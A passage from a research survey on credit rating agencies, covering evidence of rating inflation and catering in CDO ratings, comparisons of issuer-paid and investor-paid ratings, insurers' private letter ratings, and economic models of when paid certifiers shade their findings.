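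| | Benmelech and Dlugosz | Griffin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securities | 30,499 tranches held as assets inside 534 CDOs | AAA tranches issued by 2,790 CDOs |
| Period | CDOs issued in 2005–07 | CDOs issued in 1997–2007 |
| Outcome | Downgrades up to January 2008 | Defaults |
| Result | Tranches with one rating did worse | Tranches with ratings from both Moody's and S&P did worse |

*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) examines the securities, mostly mortgage securities, held in CDOs that two bond insurers, MBIA and Ambac, had guaranteed. Tranches that only S&P had rated were more likely to be downgraded than tranches that only Moody's or only Fitch had rated. Benmelech and Dlugosz interpret this as a sign of ratings shopping, but they don't think shopping explains the collapse, because more than 80% of the tranches had two or three ratings. They put more weight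 on statistical models that failed to allow for a nationwide slump. Their data stop in January 2008, before many of the downgrades.

Griffin and colleagues looked at finished CDOs and found that 84.7% of the AAA capital rated by Moody's or S&P had ratings from both. Investors mistakenly accepted lower yields on tranches with both ratings, which defaulted more often than tranches with one.

These results can both be right. An issuer might be able to sell an ordinary mortgage tranche with only one favorable rating, but leaving Moody's or S&P off the AAA tranche of a CDO would put the issuer at a disadvantage, so it had more to gain by persuading the reluctant agency to change its mind. Still, the comparison of defaults is rather weak evidence for choosing between the two theories, because in the earlier sample of 916 CDOs, Griffin and Tang found no clear relation between the number of agencies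 and later downgrades once they controlled for the year of issue.

The stronger evidence for catering comes from 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues had both agencies' assumptions. An earlier draft of the same paper (2012) explains that the agencies handled correlation quite differently. S&P simulated assets whose values moved together, while Moody's treated the pool as if it held fewer, independent assets, the number of which it called the diversity score. To see why the choice matters, suppose 100 bonds each have a 10% chance of default. The chance that more than a fifth of them default is under 0.1% if they're independent, but about 4% if they behave like 20 independent bonds.

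For the same deals, Moody's and S&P assumed default probabilities that differed by 30.3% on average and default correlations that differed by 57.2%. These assumptions, when run through a single model, produced AAA tranches that differed in size by 10.5%. Yet among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96.3% of the money was in tranches that both rated AAA.

Moody's and S&P reached agreement by departing from their models. When Moody's model produced 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P adjusted its own result upward by 7%. When S&P's view of the assets allowed 10% more AAA, Moody's moved up by 3.5%. The agencies said they worked independently and didn't discuss their results with each other, but a banker dealing with both could tell each what the other was likely to accept. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he managed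 to refuse only one particularly doubtful deal while he ran the subprime CDO business. The banker on that deal went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

A more charitable reading is that S&P treated its rival's view as evidence. A careful analyst who learns that a competent rival thinks a deal is safer might reasonably move some way towards that view, and would also adjust downwards when the rival was more pessimistic. S&P's adjustments for collateral risk do seem to have gone in both directions, which Griffin and colleagues acknowledge is consistent with this reading.

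But the data on later downgrades count against the explanation that an agency sincerely changed its mind in response to its rival's view. Larger adjustments by either agency predicted more downgrades. When S&P initially had a lower opinion of the assets than Moody's, it later downgraded the deal further than Moody's did, and the same held in reverse. So the agencies' original disagreement came back after the deals had gone bad, which a sincere change of mind wouldn't explain. Some catering seems very likely, though only one agency in each pair needed to feel the pressure, and the data don't identify whose decision it was.

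### How badly did the AAA securities do?

AAA mortgage securities lost far less than one would expect from the Senate Subcommittee's downgrade figures. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig tracked payments on mortgage securities that had no government agency guarantee. Those rated AAA had lost 2.3% on average by 2013, and subprime AAA securities did particularly well. A small share of all the securities accounted for most of the losses. Ospina and Uhlig describe the misrating of AAA securities as modest, and they think their results challenge the usual story that bad ratings were a major factor in the crisis.

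A loss of 2.3% is smaller than most people imagine these bonds suffered, but it is far above Moody's Aaa benchmark of under 0.0016% over five years. The benchmark is an average over all the ways the economy might go, while the 2.3% comes from one terrible outcome, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But if the bonds lost 2.3% in a crash like this one and nothing otherwise, they would meet the benchmark only if such a crash had less than about a 1 in 1,400 chance of happening in any five years. It seems overconfident to assume that a fall in house prices after a long boom is that unlikely.

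AAA mortgage-backed securities could come through reasonably well while AAA CDO tranches failed, because bankers had filled the CDOs with lower mortgage tranches, which took losses first. Benmelech and Dlugosz put banks' and insurers' write-downs on CDOs of asset-backed securities at $218 billion, or 42% of the crisis-related write-downs they counted worldwide. Ospina and Uhlig's results are a good reason not to call all AAA mortgage ratings worthless, but they don't show that the CDO ratings were sound.

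In *Credit Rating Agencies*, Michael Mandel (2020) of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the agencies' ratings, including those of CDOs. He took the ratings that Moody's and S&P had in place in 2006 and checked how often the securities defaulted over the next ten years. Securities with higher ratings defaulted less often, among both residential mortgage securities and CDOs. Mandel argues that the most we can reasonably expect of agencies is to rank securities correctly within a sector, because nobody can predict how deep a recession will be.

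The ranking is an achievement, and it fits the finding by Ashcraft and colleagues that ratings were informative. But an agency could raise every grade by three notches without changing the ranking. Banks' capital requirements depended on the level of a bond's rating, not on how the bond compared with other mortgage bonds.

Buyers of the 716 CDOs usually had two ratings, which agreed partly because the agencies adjusted their ratings towards each other's. This casts doubt on Mandel's further argument that agencies are under less pressure to inflate ratings when buyers insist on more than one.

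### How much of the failure was bias?

Some of the failures would have occurred even if the analysts had been disinterested. In *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing*, Luo, Tang and Wang (2009) trace part of the mispricing of CDOs to badly specified models and a shortage of historical data on the assets. Investors also read too much into the ratings. According to *CDOs and the Financial Crisis* (2012), a fair yield on a CDO tranche is much higher than a fair yield on a corporate bond with the same rating, so a buyer who treated the two as equivalent would have overpaid even if the rating was right.

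Griffin and Tang's regressions allow a rough comparison between the effects of collateral type and of adjustments. Other things being equal, AAA tranches of CDOs made from asset-backed securities fell about 11 notches further by July 2009 than AAA tranches of CDOs made from corporate bonds. An average-sized adjustment was associated with a further fall of only about 0.6 notches. CDOs of company loans had the largest adjustments of the four types in the study, at 16 points, but only 30% of their AAA ratings had been cut by then, against 79% for the asset-backed CDOs.

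The mortgage CDOs would probably have collapsed even if S&P had followed its model exactly, because the model assumed far too little correlation between mortgage securities. No sensible adjustment to the model's output would have made up for that. This seriously weakens the claim that analysts caused the crisis by inflating individual ratings.

This doesn't clear the issuer-pays arrangement, though, because the assumptions inside S&P's model may have been biased too, as Frank Parisi's complaint about market share and S&P's admissions in its 2015 settlement suggest. Griffin and Tang took S&P's correlations and asset ratings as given, so their 12.1 points measure only how far S&P went beyond its model and exclude any bias in those inputs. Total inflation could be much larger.

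False data were another cause. *Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2020), a survey of the research, concludes that banks knowingly misreported important features of the loans behind mortgage securities. An agency that trusted those reports would have inflated its ratings without relaxing any standard. Griffin also concludes that agencies catered to the banks on both mortgage securities and CDOs. He is an author of three of the CDO studies described above, which use overlapping data, so their agreement with his survey shouldn't count as independent confirmation. But two separate teams reported results that point in the same direction. Ashcraft and colleagues found declining standards, and He and colleagues found the large-issuer effect.

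Issuers paid for all the ratings in this research, including those of the 2003–04 mortgage CDOs that got almost no adjustment. To isolate the effect of payment, economists have had to compare issuer-paid ratings with ratings of the same borrowers by agencies that someone else pays.

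## Comparing ratings paid for by issuers with ratings paid for by others

Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, while S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. For almost four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds under different payment arrangements. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used these bonds to test whether S&P became more generous once issuers were paying it.

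### S&P's switch in 1974

Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave the higher ratings until S&P switched to charging issuers in 1974. S&P's ratings then rose until the gap disappeared. Comparing the two agencies helps rule out the possibility that S&P's ratings rose only because companies had become safer, since that should have raised Moody's ratings too.

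The average rise was about 20% of a rating category. If a category means a whole letter grade, such as A or BBB, which now covers three notches, that's roughly 0.6 of a notch. The higher rating cut the bond's yield by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. The rise was small next to the errors in CDO ratings, where the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, eight notches lower. But a company that sold a bond every few years had much less power over S&P than a bank with dozens of deals to place.

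The method can't rule out that some other change at S&P around 1974 raised its ratings. But Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) thought the conflict of interest was greatest for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, and they report in the journal version that S&P raised its ratings only for those bonds. A general overhaul of S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

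*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switches and reaches a conclusion much more favorable to issuer-pay. When the issuer-paid agency was the more optimistic one, the company tended to be more profitable later. Issuer-paid ratings also became better and earlier predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones. On this account, companies that paid for ratings told the agencies more, and the higher ratings were at least partly deserved.

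Better information could explain why weaker companies' ratings rose, since there is often more to learn about them than their public accounts show. It less naturally explains why ratings rose for companies likely to pay high fees. Better information should also have lowered some ratings while raising others. The average would rise only if S&P had previously marked companies down for what it couldn't see, which is possible. Ratings can also become both more informative and too generous, if an agency gets better at ranking companies but rates them all slightly higher. The 1974 evidence seems to fit this combination best.

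### Agencies paid by investors

Since the 1970s, economists have had to compare the big agencies with much smaller firms funded by subscriptions. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with one of these firms, Rapid Ratings. Moody's ratings changed less often but were slower to identify companies at risk of default. Some of that delay is deliberate because Moody's prefers stable ratings, but its ratings still lagged after the paper adjusted for this. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking companies by risk, which defenders of the big agencies say those agencies do well.

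Most of the other research uses Egan-Jones, an agency that began by charging investors. Its web page *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies* collects abstracts that mostly favor it, including one by Strobl and Xia (2012). Strobl and Xia found that S&P was more likely to give a company a higher rating than Egan-Jones did if the company had a lot of short-term debt, had a new chief executive or finance chief, or had used S&P to rate few of its bonds. In each case, S&P plausibly had more business to win or lose. A general difference in strictness between the agencies wouldn't produce this pattern. However, S&P might hear privately about a new chief executive's plans when Egan-Jones wouldn't, which could explain some of the difference in ratings.

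An investor-paid agency might also improve the ratings of its issuer-paid rivals. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones started covering it. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when, which weakens the comparison. It may have started with companies that already worried investors, and S&P may have been watching those more closely anyway. Competition from another issuer-paid agency, by contrast, seems to have made ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), discussed by Herpfer and Maturana (2025) in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that the quality of S&P's and Moody's corporate ratings fell as Fitch grew.

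More recent results are much less favorable to investor payment. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model produced stricter or more accurate ratings overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. According to Klement, an investment writer who summarised the work, S&P caught more upcoming defaults than Egan-Jones and raised fewer false alarms, over both one year and three years. S&P and Fitch are both paid by issuers but compared differently with Egan-Jones, so who pays can't be the main thing that determines how good an agency is.

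Payment by issuers may still bias an agency that is otherwise good. Herpfer and Maturana looked for this bias within issuer-paid agencies by comparing cases where a downgrade would hurt the client more or less. They used loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. Under a $2.25 billion credit facility from 2005, for example, Disney paid the same rate whether S&P rated it A+ or A, but a cut to A- would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. If the agency cares only about credit risk, that difference shouldn't affect its ratings.

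When a downgrade would have cost a company one standard deviation more, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a fall of 26% from the average. The effect was larger for the agencies' most profitable clients. Companies might choose loans that make downgrades costly because they expect to do well, but the pattern also held when Herpfer and Maturana followed the same loan over time. The effect was largely stable from 2001 to 2016 and didn't weaken after S&P and Moody's settled with the government over their mortgage ratings. This is probably the best evidence from ordinary corporate debt that agencies favor the companies that pay them.

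Investors have their own interests, however. An investor who owns a bond (a long position) gains from a high rating, and one who has bet against it (a short position) gains from a low one. Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li tested how these interests affect ratings in an experiment described in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Graduate business students acting as analysts received a rating model's output and the position of an important client. They gave higher ratings when the client was long and lower ones when it was short. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated.

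Students in an experiment risk neither their jobs nor their reputations, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real agencies. But in 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it didn't know its clients' positions, after finding that staff knew some of them. On at least three occasions, someone had passed such information to Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) also found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which would suit investors who want the extra income but have to satisfy rules based on ratings.

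### The value of private information

Issuer payment has an advantage if the companies that pay an agency also let it see more. Huang, Kraft and Wang (2023) tested this in *The usefulness of credit ratings for accounting fraud prediction*, using companies that turned out to have falsified their accounts. Public information is least reliable in such cases.

In a 2025 article for the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Huang and Wang examined 177 frauds between 1999 and 2018 at companies that both S&P and Egan-Jones rated. On average, S&P's first negative action came 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones'. The researchers then added each agency's negative actions to a statistical model that already used accounting data, share returns and other public signals. Without the agencies' actions, the model classified only 54% of companies correctly. Adding S&P's actions improved this rate by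 2.5%, and adding Egan-Jones' improved it by about 1%. S&P's actions also reduced the share of frauds the model missed, while Egan-Jones' slightly increased it.

So S&P gave a useful early warning, but the gain in accuracy was small. Huang and Wang attribute the gain to S&P's access to the companies that pay it. These companies sign confidentiality agreements and show S&P their budgets, forecasts and loan contracts. S&P's analysts also visit the premises and meet senior managers. A company committing fraud won't hand over the evidence, but a visiting analyst may notice signs that something is wrong.

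Access helps less when the client controls the data and the agency doesn't check it, as with the loan data that banks misreported before the crisis. S&P also got better at anticipating fraud after 2008, when it faced greater legal liability, while Egan-Jones didn't. Presumably S&P had received similar private information before then but used it less.

The value of access is a good reason to let raters see private records, but not to let the company choose and pay the rater. Huang and Wang suggest that regulators could require companies to disclose some non-public information to all agencies under controlled conditions. A compute auditor would likewise need a developer's private training records, but could get them through a legal right of access without being chosen or paid by the developer.

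### S&P's ratings after the fees dried up

In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (2023), Douglas Lucas uses the crisis to test whether fees alone kept subprime ratings high. Sales of new subprime mortgage bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007, and then to almost nothing. Sales of subprime CDOs fell even faster. From July 2007 to June 2009, S&P therefore had hardly any new subprime fees to win by being lenient, and it badly needed to rescue its reputation. If fees alone had kept its ratings high, S&P should have quickly cut those ratings to realistic levels.

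Lucas compares S&P's ratings in 2008 with forecasts by analysts at UBS for the bonds behind the ABX, a set of subprime price indices:

| | April 2008 | July 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds in the indices | 400 | 480 |
| UBS forecast | 292 would lose some principal | 257 would lose all principal |
| Of those, S&P still rated investment grade | 96 (33%) | 39 (15%) |
| Of those, S&P rated CC, close to default | 29 (10%) | 36 (14%) |

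In April, S&P still gave AAA ratings to 24 of the bonds that UBS expected to take losses. All 257 bonds in the July forecast eventually lost everything. S&P was also slow to downgrade CDOs. It did not give the senior AAA tranche of ACA ABS CDO 2006-2 a distressed rating until July 2008, eleven months after UBS had predicted severe losses on it.

Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts weren't good enough at judging credit risk. He thinks S&P gradually lost the skill because issuer payment let it make money for decades without it. If he's right, abolishing issuer payment wouldn't produce accurate ratings, at least not soon.

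Lucas isn't neutral, because he was an analyst at UBS until 2008, so some of the forecasts he judges S&P against are his own, and he spent much of the rest of his career at Moody's. The UBS forecasts were nevertheless right about these bonds. His other benchmark, market prices, is less reliable for AAA bonds. In July 2008, the price of insuring the last AAA bonds to be repaid implied losses of 11% to 56%, on Lucas's rough reading of the indices. Ospina and Uhlig's finding that subprime AAA securities did comparatively well suggests that market prices overstated the losses on at least some of them.

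S&P may also have downgraded slowly because it was reluctant to admit that its original ratings were wrong, rather than because it lacked skill. A rapid cut from AAA to CC would have raised the question of why the bond was ever rated AAA, and S&P had reason to expect that question in court. Griffin and Tang found that S&P left some AAA ratings in place when its own surveillance analysts' estimates no longer supported them, which fits this explanation. Those estimates mostly date from before the fees vanished, but they make it hard to believe that nobody at S&P could judge the risk. If S&P was defending ratings that it had inflated to win fees, then payment was still affecting the ratings after the fees had stopped.

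S&P still had income from other products, so a bank angry about its subprime downgrades could have taken its other deals to Moody's or Fitch. Lucas rejects this explanation because many investors insisted on an S&P rating, so a boycott would have hurt the bank, and because the finance chiefs who bought corporate ratings didn't care about subprime. He adds that banks wouldn't have let their own analysts publish such grim forecasts if they had wanted to prop up the ratings. His argument about boycotts is fairly persuasive. Herpfer and Maturana's results don't really contradict it, since the agencies in their study were lenient about a client's own rating, and leniency about a bank's old deals to protect unrelated business is a less direct favor.

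But Lucas says too little about the bonds' owners. Many were banks and insurers, including some of the banks that had arranged the deals, and their capital requirements could rise if S&P downgraded a bond far enough. Lucas himself says that investors don't want to see their bonds downgraded. S&P could have been under pressure to delay downgrades even if nobody was offering it a new deal.

Lucas found that Fitch, which issuers also paid, downgraded subprime bonds more than any other agency, although its ratings were still too high. An issuer-paid agency could therefore do better than S&P did, which fits either a lack of skill or a particular reluctance at S&P. Lucas makes a good case that removing the fee doesn't quickly repair ratings already issued, but his evidence is much weaker on whether a different payer would have kept the ratings from being inflated.

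### Private ratings for insurers

A newer dispute concerns life insurers' growing use of private letter ratings, which an agency gives to the parties involved without publishing them. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators coordinate, assigns each bond a risk grade to set life insurers' capital requirements. If a recognised agency has rated the bond, the grade follows automatically from the rating. Otherwise, the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office assesses the bond. The number of private letter ratings in NAIC filings rose from 3,879 in 2023 to 8,229 in 2024, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Small and mid-sized agencies, including Egan-Jones, issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use.

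In 2024 the NAIC published a comparison of private ratings with its own assessments, covering 109 securities that had moved in 2023 from a Valuation Office grade to a private rating. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reported that about 97% ended up with a more favorable grade and that the average improvement was 2.74 notches. That is several times the effect of S&P's switch in 1974.

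The 2.74-notch figure almost certainly exaggerates the typical difference. An insurer with a good grade from the Valuation Office has little reason to seek a private rating, and one that gets a worse private rating has little reason to use it. The 109 securities are therefore mostly those where shopping for a better rating succeeded. They show that insurers could gain a lot by switching to private ratings, but not that private ratings are generally 2.74 notches too high.

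The NAIC withdrew the report in May 2025, amid a dispute among the rating agencies. Fitch had used the figures in its own report, and a critic accused Fitch of sacrificing integrity and analytical rigor to gain market share in private credit. In The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*, Fitch replied that it had also relied on studies from 2022 with similar conclusions. The agencies on both sides stood to gain or lose business, and the withdrawal alone doesn't prove that the numbers were wrong.

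*Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a better comparison, between privately and publicly rated bonds from the same company in the same quarter. After the study controlled for the bonds' terms, the privately rated ones carried a capital charge about 1.9 percentage points lower. That is about $1.9 million less capital on $100 million of bonds, before the formula's other adjustments. A bond's charge also fell when it moved from a public to a private rating.

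Privately rated bonds are more often secured on assets, which might justify a better rating. But they yielded about 0.95 percentage points more than publicly rated bonds with the same rating, and investors don't normally demand extra yield from a safer bond. Some of the extra yield could compensate investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell, although the study controls for whether a bond was privately placed.

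The economists also found that a 2021 reform contributed to the growth in private ratings. Before the reform, every bond from AAA to A- carried the same 0.39% charge. Afterwards, charges rose in steps from 0.16% for AAA to 1.02% for A-, so each notch mattered more. Insurers facing the largest increases then bought more privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital. This made their portfolios look safer, but about half of the apparent improvement disappears when the economists correct for inflated private ratings.

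This evidence shows why having investors pay for ratings might fail when the investors are insurers. A generous rating lets an insurer hold less capital against a bond that still pays a high yield, so an agency that depended on insurers for its fees would have much the same reason to be lenient as one that depended on issuers. The evidence does not directly compare ratings paid for by different parties.

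Regulators have concentrated on checking the ratings instead. In August 2025, papers for an NAIC (2025) task force reported that a very large number of private ratings had lacked the required explanatory report at the previous year-end, and proposed a 90-day filing deadline. The NAIC had also voted in August 2024 to let the Valuation Office challenge individual ratings. KBRA, an agency active in this market, said the start had slipped past the planned date of January 2026, but in summer 2026 an NAIC task force heard that the power was operational. Under the procedure in the NAIC's issue brief, the office can ask for a rating's removal only if its own assessment differs by at least three notches, slightly more than the average gap of 2.74 notches in the withdrawn report.

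## Economic models of when a paid certifier shades its findings

Issuer-paid agencies were fairly strict at some times and very lax at others, so issuer payment seems to do much more damage under some conditions than others. Economists have built models to identify those conditions.

The main models date from 2009 and 2010. They were built with knowledge of how the boom had ended, so it isn't surprising that they fit it. They are more useful for showing which assumptions are enough to produce inflated ratings. Some of them produce inflated ratings without assuming that any analyst is dishonest.

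### The basic trade-off

Consider a firm that certifies something for a client, such as a bond or a set of accounts. Its honest finding would disappoint the client, who would take the work elsewhere. The firm could instead shade the finding, which means moving it some way towards what the client wants. In purely financial terms, shading pays if

F + B > q × L

- F is the fee for this certificate. It counts only if the firm would lose it by being honest.
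- B is the future business that the same client would bring if satisfied.
- q is the chance that outsiders discover the shading. They have to learn that the firm misreported what it found, which is harder than learning that the finding was wrong.
- L is all the future business the firm would lose if they did discover it, including B.

The inequality comes from comparing the payoffs from shading and honesty. A firm that shades collects F now and keeps all its future business unless it is caught. An honest firm gives up F and B but is certain to keep its other clients. The expected payoff from shading minus the payoff from honesty is F + B − qL, so shading is more profitable when this difference is positive.

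Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year and expects the same income for each of the next four years. Exposure would put it out of business and cost it that $40 million, and the chance of exposure is 10%. The table ignores running costs and interest:

| | 20 equal clients | One client supplies 80% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fee this year (F) | $0.5m | $8m |
| Client's business over the next four years (B) | $2m | $32m |
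| Gain from shading (F + B) | $2.5m | $40m |
| Expected loss (10% of $40m) | $4m | $4m |
| Does shading pay? | No | Yes |

The two columns differ only in the client's share of revenue, and on these numbers shading becomes profitable once that share passes 8%. Better detection does little to deter shading for the client that supplies 80% of revenue. Even if exposure were certain, the firm would do no worse by shading, because losing that client costs as much as losing its reputation.

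A certifier can gain from shading its findings even if it isn't paid for each certificate. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models an online marketplace that publishes sellers' reputations and earns a commission on each sale. The marketplace has an incentive to inflate the reputations because buyers who trust the sellers buy more.

The inequality leaves out several things. Many people won't lie for money, and some would resign first. But the person deciding may care much more about F than the firm's owners do. A manager at Moody's who could lose his job over this year's market share had little reason to weigh a scandal that might come after he had left. Exposure also rarely puts a big agency out of business. S&P and Moody's paid large settlements over their mortgage ratings and still dominate the industry.

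### Trusting investors and competing agencies

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) starts from a version of this trade-off. In its model, half of all securities are good and never default, and the other half are bad and default with some probability. An agency's analysis identifies the type correctly with a known probability, called its precision. The issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to buy and publish it. No issuer would buy a bad rating, so the agency earns a fee only when it offers a good one.

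If a security defaults, investors find out what the agency's analysis had indicated. They forgive an honest mistake, but they ignore all future ratings from an agency that lied. An agency whose analysis has come out bad will therefore lie if

fee > precision × default probability × reputation cost

The first two terms on the right multiply to give the chance of exposure, which is 9% if precision is 90% and a bad security has a 10% chance of default. A reputation worth $5 million would then keep the agency honest as long as the fee was below $450,000. If a boom cuts the default probability to 2%, the same reputation keeps the agency honest only if the fee is below $90,000. S&P charged up to $750,000 to rate a CDO.

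Bolton and colleagues' model assumes that investors can always identify a lie after a default, which the paper calls "somewhat extreme". In 2008, investigators needed legal powers to get the agencies' internal records, and the results were still open to argument. The real chance of exposure was probably well below that in the model, which makes lying more attractive.

How much an issuer will pay for an undeserved rating depends on how many investors believe it. The model divides investors into sophisticated and trusting types. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and ignore a rating it would have given regardless of quality. Trusting investors take every rating at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their pay hardly depends on the results.

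Suppose a security would earn its issuer $2 million unrated, or $3 million with a good rating if every investor were trusting. Sophisticated investors won't buy at the higher price, so if 90% of investors are trusting, the good rating brings in $2.7 million and the issuer would pay up to $700,000 for it. If 70% are trusting, the issuer would pay only up to $100,000. With the earlier $450,000 limit, the agency lies once about 82% of investors are trusting, but with the boom-time limit of $90,000, about 70% is enough. A boom probably also makes investors more trusting, since checking securities seems less worthwhile when few default.

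The assumption that investors trust ratings is a strong one, but some evidence supports it. Bolton and colleagues cite a study of mortgage securities in which the initial yields on tranches rated below AAA helped predict their performance, but the yields on AAA tranches did not. Buyers of the AAA tranches apparently had no information beyond the rating.

In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro also model a reputation whose value changes with the economy. They include competition for analysts as well as fees and default rates. When banks are hiring, an agency has to pay more to keep the staff who make its ratings accurate.

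Because the issuer decides which ratings investors see, adding a second agency can make it easier to get a favorable rating for a bad security, even though two honest ratings contain more information than one. An honest agency with 90% precision passes a bad security 10% of the time. With two such agencies whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 19%, and with three it is 27%. The issuer publishes only the favorable rating, and trusting investors don't consider that it may have withheld others.

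The second agency also does some good, because it raises from 90% to 99% the chance that a good security gets at least one good rating. But in the model, the harm is greater as long as there are enough trusting investors for issuers to target, so one honest agency produces a better result for the market as a whole than two honest agencies.

Bolton and colleagues find no general reason to expect competition to make rating agencies honest, though it would be worth having if it did, because two honest agencies are still better than one that lies. Each competitor can charge less for an inflated rating, which weakens the temptation to lie, but each also has less future profit to lose. In a simple two-period version of the model, these effects cancel out, so agencies lie under the same conditions whether there are one or two. If the chance of exposure is 9%, future business would have to matter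 about eleven times as much as current business to keep an agency honest in the first period. The two-period model can't settle how agencies behave over decades, and Bolton and colleagues leave that question open.

The model also predicts more leniency towards issuers who bring large deals or come back often, as He and colleagues found for mortgage securities. A few such issuers arranged most of the deals during the boom. In an SEC sample that Bolton and colleagues cite, 12 banks arranged 80% of the subprime mortgage deals, and 11 banks arranged 92% of the CDOs built from them.

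In June 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three big rating agencies to agree to charge issuers for their initial analysis of mortgage securities whatever the result. In the model, this stops agencies from lying because their fee no longer depends on the grade. Issuers could still hide bad ratings, so Bolton and colleagues also propose requiring agencies to publish every rating an issuer requests.

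These two rules create a new problem, because an agency that has already been paid has no financial reason to work carefully. If it cut its effort to the minimum, its ratings would be no better than a coin toss and no issuer would hire it. The economists therefore want a regulator to oversee the agencies' methods as well. They also admit that an issuer who deals with the same agency repeatedly could find ways to reward leniency over time. Upfront payment removes F from the basic inequality but leaves B.

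### Bias from honest agencies

Skreta and Veldkamp sought to explain why ratings became biased only recently, when issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. They proposed that the incentive to shop for ratings had lain dormant for decades until the assets grew more complex.

In their model, every agency's forecasts of an asset's value are right on average, and the issuer can collect several and publish the highest. The issuer gains almost nothing from this choice if the asset is simple, because the forecasts will be nearly identical. Forecasts for a complex asset can differ widely, and the highest is likely to be much too high.

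If two honest agencies make independent errors that follow a bell curve, the higher of their two ratings will be too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average. For an ordinary corporate bond, where the errors have a standard deviation of a quarter of a notch, this bias is 0.14 notches, which hardly justifies getting a second rating. For a complicated CDO, where the standard deviation is two notches, the bias is 1.1 notches, and adding a third honest agency increases it to 1.7.

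An investor who knew that the issuer had picked the better of two ratings could undo this bias by marking the rating down by 1.1 notches. The bias can therefore mislead investors even when agencies are honest, but only if those investors, much like the trusting ones in Bolton and colleagues' model, don't make this correction.

This explains the timing well, and it fits the finding by Ashcraft and colleagues that deals with many low-documentation loans, which are hard to assess, did worse than their ratings implied. It explains what happened to CDOs much less well, because issuers usually published both agencies' ratings and S&P went beyond what its own model supported.

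Shopping can also happen before any agency produces a formal rating. A banker can informally ask each agency what rating it would probably give, then hire the most encouraging one. Bolton and colleagues point out that a rule requiring agencies to publish every rating they produce wouldn't cover these conversations.

### When reputation stops working

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, use a model with a single agency to examine the agencies' defence that reputation keeps them honest. In this model, nobody buys the product without a rating. The agency's reputation rises and falls as investors learn from its record, whereas in the main model by Bolton and colleagues it is a fixed sum of money.

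In Mathis and colleagues' model, reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Otherwise there is always some chance that the agency will be too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings.

An agency's incentive to inflate ratings depends on its mix of income. Suppose it earns $90 million a year from ordinary corporate bonds and $10 million from CDOs. Inflating its CDO ratings would risk the $90 million to protect the $10 million. If the CDO boom reverses those figures, inflating the ratings would risk only $10 million to protect $90 million, so the agency's behavior can change without anyone there becoming greedier.

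A better reputation makes an agency more likely to lie, even though the agency has more to lose, because only an agency that investors trust can sell an undeserved AAA rating. The result can be a cycle in which an agency spends years building trust through accurate ratings and then uses that trust to sell inflated ones. A long record of accuracy is therefore less reassuring than it looks, especially if the agency earned it on a different product. Moody's, for example, had rated corporate bonds for most of a century before the CDO boom.

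The timing fits this model about as well as it fits Skreta and Veldkamp's, because structured securities grew to 49% of S&P's ratings revenue by 2007. Mathis and colleagues also report that, other things being equal, the three big agencies rated a growing share of subprime mortgage securities AAA over the preceding eight years. This trend is only modest support for the model, because honest optimism about house prices could have had the same effect.

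Under one proposal, issuers would pay a central platform, which would hire and pay the rating agency. Issuers would still fund the ratings, but an agency's business would no longer depend on pleasing them.

### Grades that are valuable even if nobody believes them

In all the models so far, an inflated rating is valuable because somebody believes it. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Harris, Opp and Opp, 2010) drops this assumption. Its investors are fully rational and can't be fooled on average. But a high rating on a bond still lowers the capital requirement of a bank that holds it, so the bank will pay more for the bond even if the rating contains no information.

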